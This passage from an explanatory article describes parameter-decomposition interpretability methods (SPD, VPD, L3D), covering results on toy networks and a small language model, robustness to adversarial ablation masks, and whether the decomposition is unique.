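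SPD recovered the columns of both feature-squeezing networks at almost exactly the right length, with ratios of 0.993 and 1.010. It also decomposed a three-layer network that APD could not. In another test, the researchers inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the smaller network and allowed 20 subcomponents for it. SPD used two and left the other 18 close to zero, while APD failed on this network.

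Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, because of self-repair, a subcomponent can be causally important on an input even if removing it alone would not change the network's output.

### Decomposing a language model

Random masks test typical combinations of ablations, so a decomposition can pass even if some combinations destroy the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging masks by gradient ascent, in a method they call VPD. They had also seen rank-one subcomponents that combined two unrelated functions, which showed that low rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity, so VPD penalises subcomponents that are important too often.

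VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the word embeddings. The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 are in use, and on average 205 are important at any one position in a text. The table gives the model's prediction loss with different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

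| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly shrunk | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with non-zero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The second row performs worse than the original because it omits a small remainder needed for the parts to sum exactly to the original weights. With only the important subcomponents, the model keeps most of its behaviour, but its loss of 2.94 matches what the original had reached after an eighth of its training.

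The adversary does much more damage, with a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness, but they argue that perfect robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random masks leave a typical error of about 0.03, but an adversary that removes only the downward ones causes an error of 5, even though each has little effect alone. To limit how precisely the adversary can choose such combinations, their test makes it use the same setting for a subcomponent across a whole batch of texts. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

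The decomposition has nonetheless found structure that scoring each head separately would miss. Several heads in one layer attend to the preceding words. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent (parts of the matrices that determine where a head attends) produce much of this behaviour across the heads, and ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words. Editing a single subcomponent also changed the model's predictions of emoticons. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project, found that fine-tuning worked better when restricted to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. These are a few successes on one small model, but they test the subcomponents by intervention as well as by how readable they look.

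The announcement of VPD, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The amount of computation it needs gives some reason for caution. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) offers a variant that needs less computation because it looks only for the parts a model uses on a chosen set of data. This suits someone studying one behaviour, but the components it finds don't account for everything else the model does.

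### Whether the decomposition is unique

The Shapley value is provably the only rule that satisfies its axioms, but parameter decomposition has no comparable guarantee. According to Braun and colleagues, its ability to recover a unique set of mechanisms depends on such a set existing and on the mechanisms adding up linearly in the weights.

The decomposition of the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons depended on the method. APD divided its output matrix into about 100 components, one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that they form a single component of rank 50. They attribute APD's result to a bad choice of $k$. But SPD also produced roughly one subcomponent per input when they set the penalty on importance too high, and it then matched the original's output less closely. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues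 reported that this splitting largely disappeared once they stopped masks from going below zero, so it was partly a consequence of the training procedure.

Even the correct 50 subcomponents are not unique. For any two perpendicular directions $q_1$ and $q_2$ of length 1 in a plane, the identity matrix is

$$I = q_1q_1^\top + q_2q_2^\top .$$

If the network always needs the whole matrix, every such pair is equally faithful, minimal and simple. Neurons have the same rotation problem, which here occurs inside a component. A score for $q_1q_1^\top$ alone would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, so the group has to be scored as a whole. VPD has a procedure for grouping subcomponents that are important together, but it compares them only at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions.

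The evidence on dictionary size is more encouraging. Transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a learned dictionary, learn ever narrower features as the dictionary grows. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a stricter definition of use than in the count above. This stability is good evidence against endless splitting, though two runs could produce the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently. Results from the 2025 experiments on two- and three-layer toy networks did vary with the random seed.

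A different criterion can also lead to different units. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative method, L3D, which looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples rather than the weights. These directions need not sum to the network's weights.

### Scoring the parts afterwards

Once the parts are found, credit still has to be divided among them. Causal importance can't be used as a share of credit, because two indispensable subcomponents each have an importance of 1, whatever the output. To trace how subcomponents affect one another in the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues returned to gradient attributions. They warn that these underestimate the effect of ablation when a softmax is saturated, the same problem that SPD had removed from the search for units.
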